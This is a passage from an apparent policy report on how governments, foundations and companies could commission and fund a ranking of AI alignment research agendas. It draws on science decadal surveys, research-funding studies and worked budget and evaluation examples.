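Joint commissioning would spread the risk only if the contract let the exercise continue after a government withdrew. Suppose three governments each have an independent 20% chance of pulling out over two years. If the exercise needs all three, it has a 51% chance of surviving (0.8³). If any one of them can continue alone, the chance is over 99% (1 − 0.2³). In practice, this second figure would be lower, because a recession or a change in American policy could affect all three at once, and the last remaining government might not have enough money to fund the exercise alone.

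Governments that commission the exercise should pay for it in advance and agree that the remaining sponsors can continue if any withdraw. The contract should also include a rule for changing the scope. The National Academies require every sponsor of a project to agree to a substantive change, so under their rules a government that had lost interest could block the others from adapting the exercise. Grant money is harder to protect than the panel's budget, because few finance ministries will set aside several years of money for a ranking they haven't seen. It is more realistic to ask governments to commit to one funding round and publish its amount and opening date before the panel first meets.

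## Philanthropies, companies and pooled funds as commissioners

Foundations funded alignment research years before governments did. According to the Paris Peace Forum, a small circle of specialised donors supported AI safety research until Britain set up the first national AI safety institute in late 2023, and private money still outweighs public money in the field. Private funders therefore do better than most governments on the first of the four tests, whether the commissioner has enough money to act on a ranking. They do worse on the third, because many already have a view of what the ranking should be.

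### What private funders could redirect

The Paris Peace Forum's map of private funding includes these organisations.

| Funder | Disclosed sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $330 million | All its grants on AI risk up to 2023 |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million | Expected grants from its 2025 call for technical safety research |
| Longview Philanthropy | More than $204 million | Money it directed to reducing AI risk up to June 2026, including giving it advised on |
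| Schmidt Sciences | $125 million over five years | AI2050, a programme to make AI benefit society |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum | More than $10 million | First commitments from companies and philanthropies in 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not given | Not given |

The rows cover different periods and kinds of giving, so they don't show who has the most to spend today.

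Coefficient Giving could probably commission the exercise alone. If it repeated its 2025 call for proposals, a $2 million exercise would take only 5% of the money. It also has some experience as a sponsor, since it supported the National Academies' study of machine learning in safety-critical settings when it was called Open Philanthropy.

Longview's total includes money that other donors gave on its advice. Longview could promise to recommend the panel's top agendas to them, but it could not guarantee that the donors would fund those agendas. AI2050 covers much more than alignment, and the AI Safety Fund's first commitments were not far above $10 million, which would be too little for a lone commissioner.

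The Forum estimates that philanthropies together give roughly $200 million a year to AI safety and security research. A $2 million exercise would equal 1% of that, which is a good reason for them to share the cost.

Private funders don't always pay quickly. A representative of a US philanthropy told the Forum that at least five months pass between a call for proposals and payment, and blamed board approval and the process for paying recipients, especially those outside the United States. If advice loses half its value each year, a five-month delay reduces its value by 25%. A board could instead approve the total for a grant round while the panel is still working and let staff choose the projects. If this saved two months, the loss would fall to 16%.

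Foundations can also disappear or leave a field. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed a research fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, a yearly rate equal to Coefficient Giving's 2025 call. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund closed and grantees suddenly lost their support. The Hewlett Foundation's cybersecurity programme ended as planned in 2023, after giving $160 million over a decade, but it still left a gap, as practitioners soon pointed out. A private commissioner should therefore make the same advance commitments as a government, covering the panel's budget and one grant round.

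### How a foundation writes its own priorities

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is a research agenda that a funder produced without a panel. It covers the causes of misalignment, ways to measure and correct it, and the oversight of systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with each other. The agenda has 38 headings under the label "prioritized questions" (by a count of the text) but does not rank them. Most of the headings contain several questions.

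The foundation says experts in academia, industry and nonprofits informed the agenda, but it doesn't name them, so applicants can't check whether an adviser works for a frontier developer or hopes to apply for the same money. Publishing advisers' names and interests would be an easy improvement, whether or not a foundation commissions a ranking.

Schmidt Sciences also lists work it won't fund under this call, including projects only about interpretability, safeguards that filter a model's inputs and outputs, and weapons tests that require security clearance or access to dangerous materials. Respondents to the 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues ranked weapons tests second among all research areas, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the exclusion, because a foundation can't grant security clearances. Interpretability has a separate programme at Schmidt Sciences, and developers may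 pay for filters, though the agenda doesn't give this as a reason. A panel would often be wrong to treat a funder's exclusions as judgements of importance.

Some of the agenda does reflect a research preference. Schmidt Sciences observes that most work on scalable oversight has been theoretical, and it wants to encourage experiments because it thinks models are now capable enough to make them useful. That is reasonable, but a panel might decide that the theory is still too weak to show which experiments to run. The foundation would then have to fund work it considers less timely or explain why it won't.

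The Paris Peace Forum attributes the growth of AI safety research after 2016 largely to one foundation, presumably Open Philanthropy, which could apply the same strategic preferences to fellowships, academic grants and new organisations. The Forum also cites research suggesting that themed funding programmes change the direction of research only gradually, and about as much as untargeted funding does. Both can be true if foundations influence a field mainly by paying to train people and start organisations. In that case, a ranking that affects only one themed call might change less than its commissioner expects.

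### Panel members who need the funder's money

The longer a foundation has funded alignment research, the more of the best panel candidates will be its grantees. Researchers working on AI and cybersecurity together told the Paris Peace Forum that they adapt their programmes to funders' priorities rather than to the gaps they consider most important, so some grantees would probably also follow their funder's priorities when scoring agendas for it.

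The effect doesn't require any pressure from the foundation. If six members of a 15-member panel rely on its grants, and each scores the foundation's favourite agenda one point too high, the agenda's mean score rises by 0.4. That could easily move it up a tier.

Excluding every grantee would leave too few people for the panel, so the foundation has to make it less risky for them to score honestly. Before the panel meets, it could promise that members' current grants will continue for two years whatever the ranking. It could also let someone else choose the members and agree never to see individual scores. The panel could publish separate median scores for grantees and non-grantees. A large difference would show readers which scores to check for bias, though it could also arise because the foundation funded people who already shared its views.

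The foundation's staff can influence the result even earlier, when they draft the statement of task. If they believe AI systems will soon deceive their developers, they may define severe harm in a way that largely excludes ordinary errors. A co-sponsor with different views is more likely to notice this than the foundation's own reviewers.

### The case for separate bets

Funders have good reasons not to hand their decisions to a panel. Donors supported AI safety when it was a niche subject, and a panel of leading computer scientists in 2015 might have ranked it near the bottom of its priorities. That record is evidence that donors can judge which neglected fields deserve money, but it is weaker evidence that they can choose well between alignment approaches such as debate and interpretability.

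Several funders who choose separately are also less likely to miss a good idea. Suppose five funders have $10 million each, and one agenda will turn out to matter far more than the rest. Each funder, choosing separately, has a 30% chance of picking that agenda, while a panel has a 50% chance. These numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that the panel's choice and the funders' own choices are independent.

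| Approach | Chance that the best agenda gets any money | Expected money for it |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate choices | 83% | $15 million |
| All five follow the panel | 50% | $25 million |
| Each gives $6 million to the panel's choice and $4 million to its own | 92% | $21 million |

Funders do better choosing separately if $10 million is enough for the agenda to succeed, and better following the panel if results grow in proportion to spending. The mixed approach does fairly well in both cases, unless only one funder supports the agenda and that funder's $4 million is not enough.

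Separate choices have an advantage only if funders have different views. If they read the same papers, hire from the same groups and consult the same advisers, five funders may have only two independent opinions among them. The chance that at least one funder picks the best agenda then falls to 51%, almost the same as the panel's. Funders who want to defend their independence should be able to show that their portfolios differ.

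A panel's worked budgets could also spread money across several agendas, including a few that most members doubt, rather than back a single bet. Still, a private funder should commit only part of its grants to following the ranking, and should publish that share in advance. Otherwise it could describe any grant the panel disliked as one of its independent bets.

### Whose products a company's ranking protects

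A company that pays for the exercise has a commercial stake in how research priorities are ranked. Suppose one developer keeps its models closed and a rival lets anyone download the weights. Ranking the risks of downloadable models first would draw attention to the rival's products, while ranking oversight of models that companies use internally first might lead to more questions for the closed developer.

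The AI Safety Fund reduces this problem by pooling money from competitors. Its backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and also Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. No company could easily use the fund against another. But all four companies might prefer tests that don't delay releases, and the philanthropic backers would then have to be willing to outvote them.

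The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is harder to classify. It can give money away like other foundations, but it holds a large stake in the company, so its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. A panel member with a much smaller stake would have a conflict of interest under the National Academies' rules. The foundation should therefore not commission the exercise alone.

Companies can give researchers access to their own models, which foundations can't. According to the Paris Peace Forum, industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and academia produced one, while most independent researchers depend on access that developers can withdraw. A developer could promise a fixed amount of compute and model access to every top-tier agenda before it knows which agendas those are, which would help researchers without letting the company choose among them.

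### The INTAiC roadmap

The closest current precedent for a private or mixed commissioner is in cybersecurity rather than alignment. The Paris Peace Forum and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) are running a project in which funders and researchers are supposed to agree on research priorities. It is part of the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC), which studies how attackers could use advanced AI.

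The work began with a roundtable in Paris in February 2026, followed by written consultations. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026) is the questionnaire for funders. It takes about 20 minutes to complete and was due on 19 May. It asks funders which three to five priorities are underfunded, how they choose priorities now, what they would need before joining a shared call for proposals, and what kind of governance they would trust.

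Two of its other questions would suit an alignment exercise. One is how funders can coordinate without all moving at the pace of the slowest. The other is what sums, governance and accountability would make an investment roadmap for 2027 to 2030 "meaningful rather than aspirational". Researchers received a parallel questionnaire with the same deadline.

In July, the Paris Peace Forum published a white paper based on the consultation, which covered ten countries. Funders said they coordinate ad hoc and each have their own theory of how their grants will do good. Researchers said reviewers reward predictable results and often lack the expertise to judge interdisciplinary work. The white paper describes these obstacles but does not rank research topics or estimate their costs.

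One independent researcher in Switzerland questioned whether priorities were the problem: "We already broadly know what we need to study". In this person's view, researchers mainly lack shared facilities that would make their studies safe, comparable and repeatable at scale. If five alignment teams can't test their methods on the same models, ranking their agendas won't make their results comparable. An alignment commissioner should therefore let the panel recommend shared infrastructure as well as research agendas.

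In a decadal survey, agencies set the questions and wait for a panel's answer. For INTAiC's planned AI-Cyber Research Priorities Roadmap, funders and researchers will instead agree on the priorities together and revise them as the field changes. Funders may be more willing to pay for priorities they helped to choose, but researchers would have to criticise funders' ideas in front of people who may decide their next grant. INTAiC promises in its principles that all participants will take part on equal terms, which is difficult when some of them fund the others.

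An alignment exercise could keep the benefit and reduce the pressure by giving funders and researchers separate tasks. Funders would state their budgets, legal limits and deadlines, and researchers would score the agendas without the funders. The two groups would meet again only to turn the tiers into grant rounds.

The Paris Peace Forum (2026) scheduled INTAiC's first outcomes for its meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026. Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* announces a threat index and policy briefings from another part of the project for the same dates. The Forum doesn't appear to have published the priorities roadmap yet. The roadmap would take nine months from roundtable to presentation, about half as long as a decadal survey, but the published plans mention neither outside cost estimates nor external review. It will be a useful precedent for alignment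 if it ranks priorities and names funders who commit money to them. A list of agreed themes would add little to what the Singapore meetings have produced.

### Three ways to share control

Several funders could commission an alignment exercise together in three main ways.

| Design | How it limits the largest donor | What the largest donor still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commission, separate grants | Other funders must agree to the statement of task | All its own grants |
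| Common fund | A board with voting limits decides on grants | Whether to pay into the next round |
| Independent host paid by several funders | The host chooses the panel and publishes the result without donors' approval | Its own grants, and whether to hire the host again |

Suppose four donors have annual grant budgets of $30 million, $10 million, $5 million and $5 million. Under a joint commission, they could require three of the four to approve the statement of task. The largest donor could not write it alone, but would still decide how to spend 60% of the money. This design lets the donors keep funding different approaches and pay their grants without waiting for one another. It is also the closest to INTAiC, which seeks practices that each funder can adopt within its own mandate.

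A common fund limits the largest donor's control over grants as well. If votes were proportional to contributions, that donor would win every decision with 60% of the votes. If each of the four donors had one vote, the largest would need two of the others to agree. But it could threaten to withhold its $30 million from the next round, so the limit works only if donors commit their money for several years.

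Foundations and governments already pool money in this way through the Alignment Project. The Common Good Cyber Fund, hosted by the Internet Society, also combines money from Craig Newmark Philanthropies and five countries' foreign ministries. The Paris Peace Forum expected the fund to award at least $3.5 million in 2026.

A common fund can also be slow. If each of the four donors' boards took between one and three months to approve a round, with every length equally likely, a single board would take two months on average, but getting all four approvals would take 2.6. The donors could avoid this by approving several rounds at once. A common fund also leaves rejected applicants with fewer places to try again.

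An independent host protects the panel better than either of the other designs. The host could be a national academy or a university with no package in the ranking. An AI safety organisation that helps to set priorities, as CeSIA did in INTAiC, may later want money for the same work. The donors would pay in advance and have no right to choose members, see drafts or stop publication.

Even so, a host that relies on one donor might avoid offending it. If the four donors split the $2 million cost in proportion to their budgets, the largest would pay $1.2 million. If each donor's share were capped at 40%, the largest would pay $800,000 and the others would pay $600,000, $300,000 and $300,000. Each of the smaller donors would then spend 6% of its annual budget on the exercise, which is probably close to the most it would accept.

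The host has no grant money of its own, so the exercise still needs funders who have promised to respond to the ranking. For alignment research, the best arrangement is probably an independent host for the panel, separate grants by each donor, and a small common fund for top-tier agendas that no donor chooses. If six agendas reach the top tier and each of the four donors picks three at random, any given agenda has a 6% chance of getting nothing. If the donors have the same preferences, they could all choose the same three and leave the other three unfunded. A common fund with 10% of their combined budgets would have $5 million to spend on the unfunded agendas.

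## Whether funders follow the ranking

A commissioner can promise to follow a ranking and still spend its money much as before. Astronomers and particle physicists have published priorities for decades, so researchers can compare what they asked for with what agencies built.

### What became of earlier priorities

The table counts large priorities from four exercises. For the 2010 astronomy survey, it covers only five items with a clear later history. It leaves out some lower-ranked projects, which probably did worse.

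| Exercise | Priorities counted | Finished, running or under construction | Proposed or in design | Dropped or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy survey, 2010 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| P5, 2014 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Astronomy survey, 2021 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| P5, 2023 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Two of the 2010 survey's successes are the Rubin Observatory and the Roman Space Telescope. The American Astronomical Society (2026) credited lawmakers' support for both in a message to Congress, when Rubin was complete and Roman was about to launch, 16 years after the survey. The other two successes are programmes. NASA's series of small Explorer missions reached the pace the survey recommended, while an NSF fund for mid-sized projects was still below its planned level in 2021, according to the National Academies. The fifth item, an X-ray observatory, was replaced by a US share in a European mission.

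Thomas, describing the survey's 2016 midterm assessment, reports that increasingly expensive top priorities were putting pressure on medium-sized projects.

Funders followed P5's 2014 plan, *Building for Discovery*, most closely. All three large projects it listed received money: the Mu2e experiment, upgrades to the Large Hadron Collider and a neutrino facility. *HEP Program Status at HEPAP* (Siegrist, 2016) shows that the Department of Energy (DOE) built its 2017 budget strategy around one of the panel's scenarios and added funds to speed it up. In *DOE HEP P5 Self-assessment* (Crawford, 2019), the department judged its own work and reported every project on budget and on schedule. It expected full operations at Rubin in 2023, but the next P5 report, published that December, still listed Rubin among the projects to complete and support.

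The 2021 survey's zero is less bad than it looks because two of its four major new projects are not clearly late. The four were the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a pair of extremely large telescopes, the CMB-S4 microwave background experiment and a radio array called the ngVLA. The survey's timeline allowed years for the space observatory's technology to mature and had the radio array starting construction by the end of the decade at best.

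The large telescopes are a better test. One of the two entered NSF's final design phase in June 2025, more than three and a half years after the survey came out. In *NSF & Astro2020 Priorities*, Green blames the slow progress up to that point on how NSF ran its programmes rather than on a lack of money. He argues that the agency put few if any new projects forward for construction funding. Green used to direct NSF's astronomy division and helped write the survey's charge, so he knows the process well but may be inclined to defend the survey's ambitions.

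### How the top new project lost its funding

CMB-S4 had very strong scientific support. Both the 2021 survey and the 2023 panel endorsed it, and more than 3,100 particle physicists signed a letter backing the panel's plan (*Panel recommends road map for US particle physics*, Physics Today, 2024). In May 2024, a federal advisory panel called the experiment "absolutely central" and ready for construction. The same week, NSF announced that it would not let the project enter the design stage (McKenzie, *NSF Delays Cosmic Microwave Background Experiment*, 2024).

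NSF's reason was the state of the South Pole station, where snow was deforming the buildings' steel supports. The station also lacked electrical power and beds, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Just Axed Its Boldest Cosmology Experiment in Generations*. NSF had paused new projects there in 2023, the year P5 ranked CMB-S4 first.

On 4 June 2025, the team proposed building only in Chile, for about half the original $900 million, with results in 2040 or 2041. In July, the two agencies announced that they could "no longer support" the project. Their statement, which CMB-S4 reproduces in full, gives no reason. Scientific American points to budget pressure, the fixed costs of existing facilities and a backlog of other construction. The DOE still called the scientific case strong, and both agencies planned to explore limited upgrades to existing telescopes.

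The agencies therefore dropped the panel's first choice without disputing its scientific merit. The original design failed because it depended on a shared station that the panel did not control. An alignment agenda that needs access to a frontier model could fail in the same way if nobody secures that access beforehand.

### Survey priorities in recent budgets

Congress has recently given survey priorities more money than the White House requested. ISS Tracker's *NASA seeks to accelerate development of Habitable Worlds Observatory* reports that the president's budget for fiscal year 2026 requested $3.3 million for the observatory. Congress provided $150 million.

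Congress's fiscal year 2026 spending law includes $30 million for NSF to develop facilities that the 2021 survey recommended, and it directs NSF to move both extremely large telescopes into final design (Dalal, 2026, *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Spending Bills for NSF, NASA, and DOE*). In June 2025, NSF had said it would stop funding one of the telescopes (Construction Briefing, 2025, *US pulls funding for US$2.4bn Hawaii space telescope*).

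How much the ranking contributed is hard to say. Congress rejected most of the proposed science cuts that year, giving NSF $8.75 billion when the president had asked for $3.9 billion, so the observatory might have kept some money without a survey. But the spending law refers to the survey, which suggests that the ranking at least helped lawmakers decide which projects to name.

Particle physics received $1.24 billion in 2026, three years into P5's plan. The less favorable of the panel's two official budget scenarios, which reaches $1.45 billion in 2033, implies about $1.26 billion for that year, so funding was already slightly below it.

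The White House again proposed deep cuts for 2027, including 54.7% for NSF and 46.3% for NASA science, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that in May a House bill rejected some of the most damaging cuts, and that the Senate had not yet acted.

American scientists can appeal to Congress when an agency ignores their ranking, and to an agency when Congress is slow to act. A foundation's board usually answers to nobody outside the foundation, so a private funder that commissions a ranking needs to limit its own discretion in advance.

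### Whether targeted money changes research

Funders can put money into a top-ranked agenda without changing much research, because applicants can describe their existing work in the funder's terms. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared projects and publications from European and American health programmes and concluded that strategic funding clearly reshaped the portfolio of funded projects but had a more moderate effect on the resulting research.

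*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, published by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in February 2026, compares what lead researchers published before, during and after Norwegian and Swiss grants. It found no clear evidence that grants for set topics caused larger shifts than grants for topics the researchers chose. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' wider output changed less. The study covers only publications, and RoRI warns that "targeted funding" includes very different programmes.

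Other studies find more movement, partly because they use different comparison groups. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared funded energy scientists with similar scientists outside the grant programmes. The funded group moved closer to the grant's topic. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an agency that deliberately recruits newcomers to clean energy.

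Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, compared funded applicants to a Swedish foundation's calls with rejected ones. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants, but funded and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate. Either the call changed people's plans, or it attracted people who were already changing direction. They do not claim to have separated the two.

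Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, comes closer to isolating the effect of money. He compared applicants to the US National Institutes of Health with equally good proposals but different chances of funding because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published work closer to the funder's target, but the effect faded after four to five years. He estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%.

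That is about eight times a $500,000 alignment grant. Alignment researchers may be cheaper to redirect, since moving from interpretability to monitoring doesn't require a new laboratory, but nobody appears to have measured this. Persuading established researchers to switch may also be unwise. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that moving away from familiar topics could make research less influential, and supports funding people who already work in the chosen area. But *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than repay the extra cost.

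A ranking will probably have more effect if funders use it to expand teams already working on an agenda and to recruit newcomers than if they expect specialists to switch agendas for one grant.

### Four promises and their loopholes

The simplest promise a funder can make is to publish a response to the ranking by a deadline. This takes little effort, but a response binds only the organization that wrote it. DOE slides from May 2024 went through the recommendations in P5's 2023 report one by one, including the one for CMB-S4. NSF put that project on hold the same month.

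A deadline can also prompt a funder to act without committing money. Congress gave NSF 45 days to explain how it would advance the two large telescopes, but required that final design come at no cost to the federal government. An alignment funder's response should state how much money it will provide for each agenda it accepts and when that funding will open.

A reserved share of the budget is stronger because it commits funders to a specific amount. Funders can get around it by relabelling grants they would have made anyway. The reserve can also push money towards weak applicants if an agenda has too few good teams. Funders should be able to carry unspent money into the next year, but only once, or it could keep accumulating without being spent.

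A funder with a duty to explain departures from the ranking has to give reasons for rejecting a top-tier agenda. It could evade this duty by giving vague reasons, or by keeping the agenda "under review" and never formally rejecting it. The rule should therefore count 12 months without a decision as a rejection, and require the funder to say whether the reason was a lack of good applicants, a lack of access, money from another funder or disagreement with the panel. Disagreement is a legitimate reason, and the panel can learn from it.

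The fourth promise is a public table that matches grants to priorities. For research on AI and cybersecurity, the Paris Peace Forum found no shared map of what funders support and leave out. *An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys* (2023) is a useful model. It sorts past requests by outcome and separates projects built mainly with federal money from those built mainly with other money. An alignment table needs the same distinction, because a funder that passes over an agenda has done nothing wrong if someone else has already paid for it.

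A table of grant spending by priority can mislead if one grant is counted under three priorities or if only the funder classifies the grants. Each dollar should count once, and an outsider should classify a random sample of grants without seeing the funder's labels.

### A funder with $40 million a year

Suppose a funder awards 80 new grants of $500,000 each year, for a total of $40 million. Before the ranking, it divided this money equally among 20 agendas. The panel then puts six of them in its top tier, so those six were already receiving 30% of the money, or $12 million. The funder now reserves 50% for the top tier and spends the rest as it likes.

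| How the funder keeps its promise | Top-tier money in the reserve | Top-tier money elsewhere | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves its usual mix in the other half | $20 million | $6 million | $14 million |
| Moves all its top-tier grants into the reserve | $20 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Does the same, but fills $8 million of the reserve with mislabelled grants | $12 million | $0 | $0 |

All three versions would let the funder announce that half its money follows the ranking, but whether the exercise is worth its price depends on how much money the ranking actually moves. A full edition and a light update together cost $2.5 million over two years, or $1.25 million a year. If the ranking moves $14 million a year, that money has to achieve about 9% more per dollar to cover the cost. If it moves $8 million, it has to achieve about 16% more.

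The funder should therefore promise an increase as well as a share. It could have an outsider sort last year's $12 million in spending, publish the result, and commit to putting at least $20 million in the reserve while keeping its usual mix elsewhere.

Suppose good top-tier applications for the reserve total only $15 million in the first year. The funder carries the remaining $5 million forward and explains that one agenda had no capable team. In its published response, the funder could then offer part of that money to researchers who want to enter that agenda. Myers notes that almost no major funder pays scientists specifically to change direction.

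The promise should apply to new awards rather than annual payments. If the $40 million were yearly payments on three-year grants, only about $13 million would be free in the first year, and reserving $20 million would require breaking existing commitments.

### Testing the exercise itself

The first test is whether grants changed. Counting grants is easy, but the field may have moved in the same direction without a ranking. To address this problem, RoRI's researchers used untargeted grants as a baseline. An alignment evaluator could compare the funder with others that made no commitment, and with its own earlier plans. With only one funder, these comparisons can show what happened in that case but not how funders generally respond.

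The next test is whether the forecasts were accurate. Evaluators can use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose half of the projects have a 20% chance of success and half have 60%. A forecaster who knows each project's chance would average 0.20, while one who says 40% for every project would average 0.24.

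The third test compares success rates for top-tier agendas with those for the rest. In the honest version of the example, the funder makes 52 top-tier grants and 28 others each year. The table shows how many finished grants are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that the first results arrive 14 months after the ranking, that the funder awards one round of grants a year and that every grant gives a clear result.

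| Question | Results needed | Earliest answer after the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Do informed forecasts beat a constant 40%? | About 160 | 26 months |
| Do top-tier grants succeed 40% of the time and others 20%? | About 180 | 38 months |
| Do top-tier grants succeed 40% of the time and others 30%? | About 790 | About 10 years |

None of these answers would be available before a second edition at 24 months. By then the evaluators would have 80 results, which would give them only about an even chance of detecting the forecasters' skill. A commissioner shouldn't cancel the exercise or declare it a success on that evidence. If the ranking improves success rates only from 30% to 40%, a single funder will probably never be able to show the improvement, because the agendas will have changed long before the tenth year.

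The comparison is also unfair unless "success" means the same thing in both groups. A team building a monitor may pass an easy test while a theory team fails a hard one. Before the results come in, judges who don't know an agenda's tier should rate each test's difficulty and usefulness.

A lottery would give cleaner evidence about whether money redirects researchers. Suppose the funder has 40 almost equally good applications each year and funds 20 of them at random. If 60% of winners and 40% of losers still work on the agenda three years later, evaluators would need about 97 people in each group to detect the difference. One funder would need eight years, five to recruit them and three to follow them. Four funders using the same rules could finish in a little over four years. Because Myers found that effects faded after four to five years, evaluators should follow at least some of the researchers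 for longer.

Evaluators also need to check whether the ranking does harm by narrowing the range of topics studied. *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice* used 65,000 British and Danish grants to study how concentrated and targeted funding reduces the variety of topics. It found that the best-funded researchers mainly work on the topics and disciplines with the most funding success. A ranking could strengthen that pattern by showing every funder and applicant which topics are likely to win grants.

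One way to measure herding is the effective number of agendas, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared funding shares. With 20 equally funded agendas, it is 20. In the honest version of the example, the six top-tier agendas share 65% of the money and the other 14 share 35%, so the effective number falls to about 12.6. Each of the 14 goes from $2 million a year to $1 million, or from four grants to two. If the funder gave everything to the top tier, the effective number would be 6.

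The commissioner should calculate this number for all funders together, since concentration by one funder does little harm if others support different work. It should also track applications and publications, including those of people who didn't get grants. In Mancuso and Broström's study, rejected applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic as much as winners did, so a ranking could draw people away from an unpopular agenda even if they never receive a grant.

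A small agenda can disappear before a statistical test detects the loss. If only three teams work on it and two leave, the evaluator should interview them rather than wait for a larger sample. The commissioner could set a funding floor in advance, such as $1 million a year from all funders combined, and review any agenda that stays below it for two years. The review might conclude that the agenda should end. If not, a small grant could keep one team and its students working until the next edition.
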